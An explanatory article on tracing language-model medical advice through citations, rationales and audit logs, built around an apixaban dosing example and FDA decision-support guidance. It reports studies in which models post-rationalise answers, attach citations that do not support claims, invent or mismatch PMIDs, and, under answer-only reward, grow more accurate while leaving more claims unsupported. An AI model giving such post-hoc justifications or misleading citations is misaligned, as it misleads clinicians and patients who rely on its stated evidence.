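# Tracing medical recommendations made by language models: citations, rationales and audit logs

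## What it means to trace a medical recommendation

Doctors use language models, which are computer programs that generate text in reply to text, to look up treatments and doses, and patients use them to ask about symptoms and prescriptions. The replies often read like a colleague's advice but give little indication of the evidence behind them. Tracing a recommendation means following it back to the source documents, the patient data, and the model and version that produced it. The record of these origins is the recommendation's provenance. A trace is anything that a system keeps or displays so that someone can follow the recommendation back. It can be a citation to a published source, a rationale (the reasons a model writes out for its advice) or an audit log, which records in time order what went into the system, what came out and what people then did.

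### One patient, one dose

For example, a doctor might be treating an 84-year-old patient who weighs 57 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. The patient's blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly, is 1.2 mg/dL. The doctor enters these facts and asks a language model which anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting) to prescribe, and at what dose. The model recommends apixaban, 2.5 mg twice daily.

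Most patients with atrial fibrillation take twice that dose. The US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban (brand name Eliquis), in its April 2025 revision, sets 5 mg twice daily as the usual dose. It reserves 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria:

- age 80 or over
- body weight 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more

The patient meets the age and weight criteria but not the creatinine criterion. The label requires only two of the three, so the model's dose matches it.

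The rule goes back to ARISTOTLE, the trial that compared apixaban with the older anticoagulant warfarin. *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion* reports that the trial used the same two-of-three test and that only 4.7% of the apixaban group got the lower dose. Doctors have since prescribed the lower dose more freely. *Clinical Patterns and Appropriateness of Apixaban Dosing in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Gouda, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) examined US health records of 45,947 patients who took apixaban between 2015 and 2019. About 15% were on the reduced dose, and 61% of those did not meet the criteria for it. Compared with patients who were correctly on the full dose, those wrongly given the reduced dose had a higher death rate (an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.77) but no clear difference in strokes or major bleeding. This pattern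 may mean that doctors reduced the dose for patients who were already sicker, so it is weak evidence that the lower dose itself caused deaths.

Giving old patients 2.5 mg is a common habit, and sometimes it is also the correct result of a rule. A model could reach 2.5 mg for the 84-year-old by following the habit or by applying the rule, and the doctor would see the same dose on the screen.

### Where the model's answer comes from

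A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

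The model's weights are the numbers that turn text into probabilities. Training consists mostly of adjusting them on a very large body of text until the model predicts the next token well. The model writes "2.5" after "apixaban" in the answer because the prompt and the weights together made "2.5" likely, and it can do this without looking anything up.

A language model can generate reasons and references one token at a time, like the rest of its answer. If it writes the dose first and the reason second, the written reason cannot have influenced the dose. Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the final answer, which makes it possible for the written reasons to influence that answer.

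Model memory is what a model can state from its weights, without a document in its input. Since the apixaban rule appears in the label and in the medical literature, a large model can probably reproduce it from memory. But it might instead give an older version or get a threshold slightly wrong.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search. A hospital might load drug labels and guidelines into a collection and cut them into passages. When the doctor's question arrives, a search program finds the best-matching passages and pastes them into the prompt. The model writes its answer token by token as before, but the label's dosing paragraph is now part of the text it works from. The hospital can update the collection without retraining the model. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on tying generated text to evidence and counted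 126 approaches that bring in outside sources when answering, against 25 that work from the weights. They also point out that standard RAG does not supply citations by itself. The designer has to add a mechanism that links statements to passages.

When a model uses retrieval, its answer can come from the retrieved documents or from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a question about the capital of Germany and a prompt containing a document that names Berlin. The model may take "Berlin" from the document, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite the document because it agrees. Either way, the output is "Berlin" with a citation to that document. The second process is called post-rationalisation, which means answering first, from memory or a shortcut, and then attaching a source or reason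 that fits.

### Four questions about the answer

Suppose the apixaban recommendation comes with the dose, a link to section 2.1 of the label, and a sentence stating the patient's age and weight. A doctor, or a reviewer months later, can ask four different questions about it.

| Question | Trace that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Is the advice right? | None directly; someone has to check it against the patient and current evidence |
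| Does a source support it? | Citation |
| Did that source or reason produce it? | Rationale, provided that someone has tested it |
| Can someone later reconstruct what happened? | Audit log |

Whether the advice is right depends on more than the three numbers in the dosing rule. The rule covers only nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, and the label does not recommend apixaban for anyone with a prosthetic heart valve. Some other medicines, such as ketoconazole and ritonavir, raise the level of apixaban in the blood. Patients on 5 mg who take such a drug should halve the apixaban, while patients already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. A recommendation with a perfect citation could still be dangerous if the doctor's question left out the patient's other prescriptions.

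A citation is meant to show that a source supports the recommendation, but the reader has to open the source to check whether it does. The label gives the dose "2.5 mg twice daily" for other uses: after hip or knee replacement, and to prevent new clots in people who have had at least six months of treatment for clots in the leg veins or lungs. A link to either passage would lead to the right document and the right number but would not support the advice for a patient with atrial fibrillation.

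A claim can also be false even when its cited source supports it. Suppose the model adds a reassuring line about bleeding, saying that andexanet alfa can reverse apixaban's effect. The April 2025 label supports this, since it describes the agent as available for adults. But Oliver (2026), in *Andexxa Withdrawn from US Market*, reports that AstraZeneca withdrew the drug effective December 22, 2025, after a trial indicated that its risks outweighed its benefits. It had been the only FDA-approved drug for reversing apixaban, according to The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026). Once the withdrawal took effect, the April 2025 label would have supported a false statement about what a US hospital could obtain.

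A model can also give the right advice with bad support. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly recommends a heart drug but credits it with a 38% reduction in events, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believes the larger figure may monitor the patient less closely or dismiss an alternative. The paper also describes training a medical model that searches for evidence. One stage of training rewarded the model only for correct final answers. During that stage, accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or cited a passage that did not back them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

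Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model answering from memory and adding justifications afterwards. That is plausible, but the measure only checks whether the cited passage supports the claim, so a supported claim would pass even if the passage had played no part in the answer.

Whether a source or reason produced the answer is a question about cause, and reading the output cannot settle it because post-rationalisation can yield the same words. A rationale reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and a citation often gives the same impression, but either could have been added afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only when the source both supports the statement and causally influenced it. An ablation test can provide evidence of influence by removing one stated reason from the input and checking whether the answer changes. Without the weight,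 the 84-year-old is known to meet only one criterion, so if the model applies the rule, its output should include a request for the weight or a dose that is conditional on it. If the output still recommends 2.5 mg without comment, the weight probably did not drive the original answer, even if the rationale cited it.

Reconstruction becomes urgent when something goes wrong, such as when the patient has a serious bleed three months later and the hospital wants to know how the dose was chosen. By then the chart may show a creatinine of 1.7, the link may open a newer revision of the label, and the vendor may have replaced the model. Asking the model again would not show what happened, because tokens are usually chosen partly by chance and a new version has different weights. A log written at the time would contain the creatinine value of 1.2, the passage as retrieved, the model version, the output,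 and whether the doctor accepted it. What else it should contain depends partly on what regulators require. Even a complete log records a rationale only as the model wrote it, and that rationale may be false. But an investigator can use the exact inputs in the log to rerun the case with one fact changed, as long as the old model is still available.

### Justification and explanation

A justification of the advice is a set of good reasons for it, while an explanation is an account of why the model gave it. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) cites some authors who treat the two words as synonyms and others who distinguish them. The distinction is worth keeping in medicine. Hatherley argues in *Data over dialogue* (2025) that work on explainable medical AI has concentrated on explanation and neglected justification, and that the two overlap but are "far from identical".

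Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on. If a doctor prescribes 2.5 mg because the ward always gives that dose to the elderly, the drug's label may support the dose in a particular case, but the doctor didn't choose it for that reason. Philosophers also debate what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes causal theories, which hold that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason caused it in an appropriate way. We can apply this idea to a language model without assuming it has beliefs, by asking which parts of the input or the weights caused its answer.

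In the apixaban case, a recommendation can be justified without being explained. The patient is 84 and weighs 57 kg, so the label's rule applies and supports a dose of 2.5 mg. A doctor can check this justification in under a minute, and it holds however the model reached its answer. It therefore doesn't show whether the model counted the label's criteria or followed a habit of giving old people the smaller dose. Both methods give the same dose for this patient, but they give different doses for an 84-year-old with the same creatinine who weighs 75 kg. That patient meets only one criterion, so the labelled dose is 5 mg. A model that counts criteria will recommend that dose, while a model that follows the habit will recommend half of it.

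With the heavier patient, a recommendation can be explained without being justified. Suppose the model recommends 2.5 mg, and engineers find that varying the weight and creatinine doesn't change the dose, but lowering the age to 70 changes it to 5 mg. This is good evidence that the model reduced the dose on age alone, which is not a sufficient reason under the label. If the model's written rationale gave age alone as the reason, the rationale would be faithful, but the advice would still be wrong.

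A model can also give bad reasons for a right answer. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, includes a worked example with CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a points score for stroke risk that helps doctors decide whether a patient with atrial fibrillation needs an anticoagulant. The patient is 58 and has diabetes. The written steps compare the patient's weight and creatinine with an age threshold, skip the second age rule, infer high blood pressure from a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL instead of reading the clinical note, and merge two items that need separate scoring. The total still comes to 2, with anticoagulation indicated, and the example is labelled "correct by coincidence". A reviewer who checked only the final answer would count it as a success, even though the steps don't justify it and the patient's notes supported a sound justification.

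Readers differ in how much explanation and justification they need. *CheXplain* (2020), a study of how physicians work with AI analysis of chest X-rays, recommends more explanation for radiologists, who analyse the images, and more justification for the referring physicians who use the results. By the same logic, the doctor treating the 84-year-old mainly needs to know whether 2.5 mg suits this patient, and can mostly determine that from the label and a current medication list. A hospital that plans to rely on the model for thousands of patients needs the explanation more, because it can help predict how the model will handle the patient who weighs 75 kg.

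## Why a model's recommendation comes without its reasons

When a model recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban from memory, nothing in its weights links that dose to the drug label or any other document.

### Many documents, one set of weights

Training software adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of text. One batch can change nearly every weight, and the next batch, of unrelated text, changes the same weights again. After trillions of tokens, each weight is the sum of a huge number of small adjustments. The software does not record which document contributed to which adjustment.

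Even a small piece of medical knowledge can appear in a very large number of documents. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) estimates that about 111,000 documents in Dolma, a public collection of training text, use "AFIB" to mean atrial fibrillation. Of the documents it sorted by type for that abbreviation, 30% were news articles. A model trained on Dolma could have learned the term from any mixture of these documents, so it has no single source to cite.

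A retraining experiment gives some idea of how widely facts are spread through training text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names (Warsaw and Poland, for example) that occur together at least 10 times. For every fact the model had learned, they deleted all the sentences they could find that contained both names, and those that contained only one if that name was fairly uncommon. They then trained a second model on the remaining text, and accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

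That small drop makes the facts look more robust than they were, because the deletions also removed wrong answers that had competed with right ones on other questions. By the paper's figures, the first model had learned about 660 facts, and the second lost 261 of them but still got about 400 right. Those must have come from indirect evidence, lucky guesses or mentions that the filter missed.

### What training rewards

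In the first stage of training, a model gets the same credit for predicting the next token correctly whether the text came from a trial report or a blog. Developers then train it on whole answers. Often, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For questions with a known answer, software can check the result. Neither method rewards evidence unless the developer makes evidence part of the score. When Chen and colleagues rewarded their medical model only for correct answers, it became more accurate but supported a smaller share of its claims.

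A grader has to check evidence in order to reward it. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026), three language models scored answers about rare nerve and muscle diseases for verifiability, on a scale of 1 to 5. Answers that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory averaged 4.34. Answers with PubMed citations, from a system the team built around a database of linked medical facts, averaged 4.59. The team then gave the same three models a report on which citations existed and what the cited papers were about. The average for answers from memory fell to 1.38, while the average for the cited answers was about 4.65.

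So in the first round, the judges were mostly scoring how well referenced the text looked. The team used these small, cheap models only to evaluate answers, but a developer who used such scores as a training reward would be rewarding the appearance of evidence. Three neurologists who scored some of the same answers, without knowing which system wrote them, were stricter. Their average verifiability scores for the answers from memory ranged from 2.35 to 3.03.

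### Hidden and summarised reasoning

The largest commercial developers mostly withhold the long chain of thought that many current models write before they answer, where a doctor might expect to find the reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers that covered GPT-5.5 in June 2026, states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning and that developers get a summary only if they request one. In a sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only the 162 that were not reasoning.

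OpenAI also offers the reasoning in encrypted form, so a developer can send it back to the model later in the conversation. A hospital could store the encrypted block with the patient's record but could not read it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar policy in July 2026. The visible "thinking" text was always a summary, and many models returned none by default. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, a documentation page from 2025, a different model writes the summary, and the company summarises to prevent misuse. According to an earlier version of the page, current in June 2025, the model doing the reasoning does not see the summary. At that time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full thinking. By April 2026, according to *Building with extended thinking*, the newer Claude Mythos Preview returned no thinking text unless the developer requested a summary.

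A model can fail to return a summary of its reasoning even when asked for one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a contributor confirmed that one of the summary settings was returning nothing on several GPT-5 models.

Summarizing a model's reasoning can also omit some of the reasons. Suppose the raw reasoning on the 84-year-old patient began with "elderly, so the usual reduced dose" and only afterwards checked the weight and creatinine. The summary might include the check but omit the initial rule of thumb. The hospital could not tell, because it does not have the raw reasoning to compare with the summary. A hospital that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can keep the whole chain of thought, but it would still need to test whether that text reflects what led to the answer.

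### Judgements that guidelines leave out

Some reasons are missing because nobody wrote them down. The apixaban dosing rule is unusually explicit, with three thresholds and a count of how many the patient meets, but it does not settle whether an 84-year-old who keeps falling should take an anticoagulant at all. To decide that, a doctor weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed and asks what the patient wants, then may record only the drug and the dose. A model can learn the usual conclusion from such records without encountering the reasoning behind it.

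Experts can also apply different standards without stating them. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, two senior neurologists independently scored the same 11 answers. They largely agreed on verifiability (rank correlation 0.79), but showed no agreement on whether a general practitioner could safely follow the answer without a specialist (−0.09). Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to different views of what a general practitioner can safely do alone. That explanation is plausible, though the sample is small, and a model asked to justify either neurologist's view would have trouble finding a passage to cite.

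A trainee neurologist on the same panel marked answers down for citing sources for facts that specialists know by heart, such as the antibody subtypes of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. Specialists who share this view probably leave the same facts uncited in their own writing, some of which becomes training text.

### Citations written from memory

One remedy is to tell the model to cite its sources. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 36 clinical scenarios about three pairs of neuromuscular diseases that doctors can confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. The scenarios asked for diagnoses, treatment plans and the expected course of the disease. The models had no search tool, so they generated every reference from memory. The team looked up each reference's PMID, the number that identifies an article in the PubMed database.

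Four models first answered without being told to cite, and none gave a relevant PMID. GPT-4.1 gave two PMIDs, both for papers in unrelated fields, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3 gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references by author and year, but the team could not match any of them to a single publication. A PubMed search for one of these, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returned more than 600 results.

The team then told three models that they must cite a PMID for every clinical claim. The models complied, with these results:

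| Model | PMIDs given | Relevant | Real, but unrelated field | Not in PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

"Relevant" is a loose standard here. A program passed a paper if its title or subject headings contained a disease term, and some of the terms were broad, such as "corticosteroid" and "cardiomyopathy". A paper could pass without supporting the claim it was cited for. The program may also have rejected a few useful papers because they used none of the terms.

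The high share of real but unrelated papers makes sense given how PubMed assigns PMIDs. It numbers articles roughly in sequence, regardless of subject, and holds around 40 million of them, so most numbers up to about 40 million belong to an article. A model that generates a plausible eight-digit number will therefore usually hit a real article on another topic. Guessing alone would rarely hit a neuromuscular paper, though, so the 15.3% suggests that Opus had memorised some genuine PMIDs.

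A real but irrelevant paper is harder to catch than an invented one. Older models often invented web addresses. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports a test in which four of five models invented addresses for a significant share of their sources. Readers can spot an invented address as soon as they click on it, and software can check thousands automatically. The same kind of check would catch the 34 nonexistent PMIDs from Opus but pass the other 543, of which 84% belonged to papers in the wrong field.

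Someone has to read at least the title to catch a citation that links to the wrong paper. A title about crop disease would be obviously wrong, but one about a related nerve disease might not be, and a busy doctor may stop checking once the link opens a genuine PubMed page. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical answer contains 28 clinical claims and that checking them all by hand takes about 70 minutes. At that rate, a doctor could check perhaps six in a 15-minute consultation.

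The team tried one instruction on three models and asked only about rare diseases, so the evidence is narrower than the paper's conclusion that bigger models and better prompts will not close the gap. A model might do better on the ARISTOTLE trial, which many more papers cite. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust any PMID that a model wrote without a search. A system that searches PubMed first can copy the PMID from the record.

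### Matching an answer to the training text

If the weights contain no index, someone who has the training text can try to build one from outside. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, did this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The tool compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text, without crossing from one sentence into the next.
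2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and the answer.

The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. The program can halve the range at each step, as a person does with a dictionary, so about 40 steps are enough for a trillion tokens. The search took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. A company can afford such a machine, but the tool also needs the complete training data. A hospital that uses a commercial model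 usually cannot access that data, so only the vendor could run the tool.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is neither a cause of the answer nor evidence for it. The phrase "2.5 mg twice daily", for example, would also match documents about hip replacement. GPT-4o rated 63% of the tool's top-ranked documents as relevant to the exchange. Even a relevant match shows only that the words were in the training data, and the model might have produced the same sentence from many other documents.

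The tool can also miss the true source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the real source no longer ranked first. A model that writes "half the usual dose" where the label has "2.5 mg" would cause the same problem.

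### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions deal with cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer removed one training document and trained the model again. Since nobody can retrain a large model once per document, the method works from the finished model:

influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is a list with one number per weight, showing how much a small change in that weight affects the model's prediction error for the document, and g(a) is the same list for the answer. H is a table describing how the training error curves as pairs of weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a change in the training data into an estimated change in the weights. A large positive result means that removing the document should make the answer less likely.

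For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so researchers approximate it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compressed each document's list to about 65,000 numbers. Their index covered all 365 million passages used to train their 8-billion-weight model and took up 87 terabytes, even though the training text was only about a thirtieth the size of OLMo's. According to *TiKMiX* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied influence functions to a model with 50 billion weights in 2023, but scoring every training example separately still takes too much computation to be practical at the scale of full training.

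Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation, because it requires retraining. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, this took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

Chang and colleagues compared their influence method with an ordinary keyword search on about 5,400 factual questions. Keyword search put a passage stating the fact among its top 10 results for 85% of questions, against 52% for the influence method. They then trained the model for one extra step on each retrieved passage. Passages from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer over 2.5 times as much as passages from keyword search. The results show that the passages that best justify an answer are often different from those that most affect it and so help explain it.

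In one example, the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city because the name is Ethiopian. A doctor who checked the answer against a biography would find it well supported but would not learn that the model may have guessed.

In larger models, the influential passages stated the fact more often. In the much smaller models that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, at most 35% of the top 10 sentences for a fact contained both names in the fact. With the Wikipedia model and one of the methods they compared, 66% contained only one of the names.

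Some of these odd results may reflect errors in the method. The formula assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error, which it rarely does, and the effect it tries to estimate can vary with the random choices made in training. Removing documents one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If 500 documents state the apixaban rule, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each could score near zero even though the model learned the rule from them.

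### Medical uses so far

Jia and colleagues searched the training text by topic, a simpler approach that suits medicine better for now. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism, and found documents in which each claim's two key terms appeared close together. GPT-4o then classified a sample of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. Of the sampled Dolma documents that took a side on vaccines and autism, 31% supported the link, which scales up to an estimated 46,000 documents. Supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

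Support was highest for the claims that magnets relieve arthritis and that fluoridated water raises cancer risk. None of the three tested models with public training data denied either claim. This is a correlation across only 12 claims, and the team did not retrain a model without those documents. The wording of the question also mattered. Four general-purpose models denied the false claims in 85% of answers when asked whether there was any evidence for them, but in only 54% when the question assumed the claim was true ("How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"). The training text was the same in both cases, so it alone cannot explain a particular answer.

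The same kind of search can explain a gap in what a model has learned. Doctors write "AVSS" for "afebrile, vital signs stable", and it appeared 10,766 times in one set of hospital notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could interpret it. Developers can act on findings like these by adding clinical text to the training data or filtering out unreliable health sites. Jia and colleagues suggest next using influence functions to estimate which documents led to a particular right or wrong answer.

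## Deciding what the trace must show, and to whom

The first step in designing a trace is to identify who will read it. A doctor choosing a dose for the 84-year-old needs a few facts within about a minute. An investigator who examines the patient's bleed three months later needs the full record and can wait a day for it. In the full record, the doctor would have trouble finding the three numbers needed to choose the dose.

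### Four readers and their needs

| Reader | What the trace must show | How soon | How much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor deciding now | Patient data used, the rule or evidence, how the patient fits it, what is missing | With the recommendation, readable in about a minute | The deciding facts, with links to the full sources |
| Patient | What the advice rests on, what the system does not know, when to ask a professional first | With the answer, before the patient acts | Little, in plain words |
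| Hospital investigating harm | Exact inputs, retrieved passages, model version, output, what the doctor did | Within hours or days, possibly years after the event | Everything, in its original form |
| Regulator | How the developer built and tested the system, how it performs across many patients, what has changed | Before sale, then at intervals and after incidents | Summaries, with single cases on request |

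Three lines can show the doctor the deciding facts: age 84 (criterion met), weight 57 kg (met) and creatinine 1.2 mg/dL (not met). The weight and creatinine need dates, because a weight from two years ago could wrongly place the patient above or below the 60 kg threshold. The screen should also show what information the system lacked. Without a medication list, it could not have checked for interacting drugs, and the doctor needs to know that before prescribing. The rest can go behind links, since a doctor has no time to check every claim and is unlikely to use a trace that gives them all equal prominence.

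Patients often can't tell which facts matter. Someone who takes 5 mg and reads that people over 80 take half as much might halve the dose without asking anyone. A trace for patients should list all three criteria in plain words and show, for example, that the system did not have the latest creatinine result. A link to prescribing information written for doctors is much less useful to patients.

The investigator needs the original text because the error may lie in something a summary left out. A regulator is usually more interested in patterns of error that are visible only across many cases, such as the software also recommending 2.5 mg for 84-year-olds who weigh 75 kg.

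### When a trace keeps software outside device regulation

In the US, what the doctor can see also helps determine whether the software is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The agency explains how it reads the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 29 January to replace a version of 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria in it come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

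1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record, a clinical study or a guideline.
3. It gives or supports advice to a health professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the advice, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

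Software that fails one of these is a device, and its developer may need FDA authorisation before selling it.

The apixaban software can meet the first two criteria fairly easily. A single creatinine result and a drug label both count as medical information. The software can also take the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a written report, but it would fail the first criterion if it analysed the heart tracing itself.

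The third criterion covers only advice to professionals. An app that recommended the same dose directly to the 84-year-old, with the same sources, would meet the definition of a device however good its trace. Under other policies, though, the FDA does not enforce the device requirements for some lower-risk software.

The FDA also reads the third criterion as excluding software that provides a specific treatment output or directive, and "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" looks like one. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single output as a device, and that the new approach leaves the FDA free to start enforcing the rules in these cases.

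Recommending the 84-year-old's dose probably qualifies, because the label gives one dose for such a patient. One of the FDA's examples of software outside device regulation recommends how to use a drug in line with its current label, as long as the software also meets the fourth criterion. Whether a patient who keeps falling should take an anticoagulant is a harder case because there is more than one reasonable answer, and software that presented only one would risk being classed as a device. A list of options with the evidence for each would be safer legally and probably more useful to the doctor.

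### What the fourth criterion asks for

The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting the last criterion, but developers may use other methods that achieve the same result. The right-hand column applies the recommendations to apixaban.

| FDA recommendation | What the apixaban software could provide |
|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended users and the patients covered | For doctors choosing a dose for adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation; not for emergencies |
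| Identify the inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | Age, recent weight, recent creatinine, complete medication list |
| Describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the software | A language model that searches current drug labels; the data behind it; test results, including for the very old and people with poor kidney function |
| Show relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | Two of three criteria met, so 2.5 mg; no medication list found |

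The first three can be in the software or in its labelling (the documents that come with it). The fourth has to appear in the output for each patient. The FDA also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader.

The doctor must be able to identify and access the sources, and guidelines need a date or version. In a footnote on drug labels, the agency adds that software should keep its information up to date, display the source prominently and let users reach the latest version. Its example is a direct link to DailyMed, a US government website that publishes drug labels. Such a link would protect the doctor from an outdated dosing rule, but it would not have revealed the withdrawal of andexanet alfa until someone revised the apixaban label.

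Two of the FDA's examples show how much can depend on the trace alone. In both, software ranks drugs for a patient by analysing a database of clinical studies. The cancer software meets the criterion because it gives the doctor:

- the full reports of the studies, with a short summary of each one's strength
- an account of how the developer selected them
- the studies that best match the patient
- the warnings from the current drug labels

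The depression software clearly identifies its users, patients and inputs, but it fails because it does not provide the full study reports or point out the studies closest to the patient. This matters for retrieval systems that search PubMed, where many records contain only an abstract, because a citation to an abstract may not be enough if the recommendation relies on the study.

A third example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and summarises the algorithm's performance. The software still fails, partly because the doctor can't see which inputs it took from the record or whether the test data were independent of the training data.

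### Decisions that cannot wait

Software that advises doctors on critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion whatever it displays, because the FDA considers doctors unlikely to have enough time to independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions.

Choosing a long-term apixaban dose in a clinic is rarely that urgent. But suppose the patient arrives in the emergency department with a serious bleed, and the software recommends a treatment to reverse the drug. In a very similar example, the FDA classes as a device software that estimates the likelihood of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and recommends the antidote for patients at high risk. By the same reasoning, the software recommending the reversal treatment would be a device too, even with a perfect citation for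 every sentence.

The boundary between those cases is unclear. In the FDA's examples, software that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours is a device, while software that predicts unspecified "future" events can escape enforcement. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time critical". The 29 January version removed a reference to urgency left over in the 6 January version. Several examples still list urgent software as failing both criteria, though the result for the developer is the same whichever criterion it fails.

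### Whether the rule requires an account of the model's computation

The FDA asks developers for sources, data, logic and validation, but not for a description of what happens inside a model between the prompt and the answer. It asks for "a summary of the general approach", and its list of possible approaches includes AI and machine learning alongside expert panels and pooled analyses of studies. The same recommendation applies whether the software is simple or complex, proprietary or open. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the 2026 text to require less detailed disclosure than the 2022 text, whose demands they considered virtually impossible to meet.

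The FDA comes closer to asking for an explanation in two passages of the guidance. It considers it helpful for doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. It also faults the mammogram software for giving no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Those variables are causes of the recommendations. The developer of an ordinary dose calculator can read them off the formula. A language model has no such formula, and if the developer asks the model to list its own key variables, the list may be a post-rationalisation. The FDA doesn't recommend a test for distinguishing a true list from one that is only plausible.

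So a model that follows the habit of halving the dose for old patients could produce a satisfactory trace for the 84-year-old. The habit would show up in the validation results only if the developer reported results separately for patients like the one who weighs 75 kg.

A developer who tells doctors which variables influenced a recommendation is making a factual claim about the model. It would be sensible to test that claim with ablations first, although the guidance doesn't mention them.

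Another option is to keep the language model out of the decision, though this works only where someone has written down the rule for making it. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product called UpDoc, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes as a deterministic protocol with a conversational interface. For apixaban, a model could collect the age, weight and creatinine, and ordinary code could apply the label's rule. The developer could then state exactly why the software produced the dose, although the model might still misread the chart.

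### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

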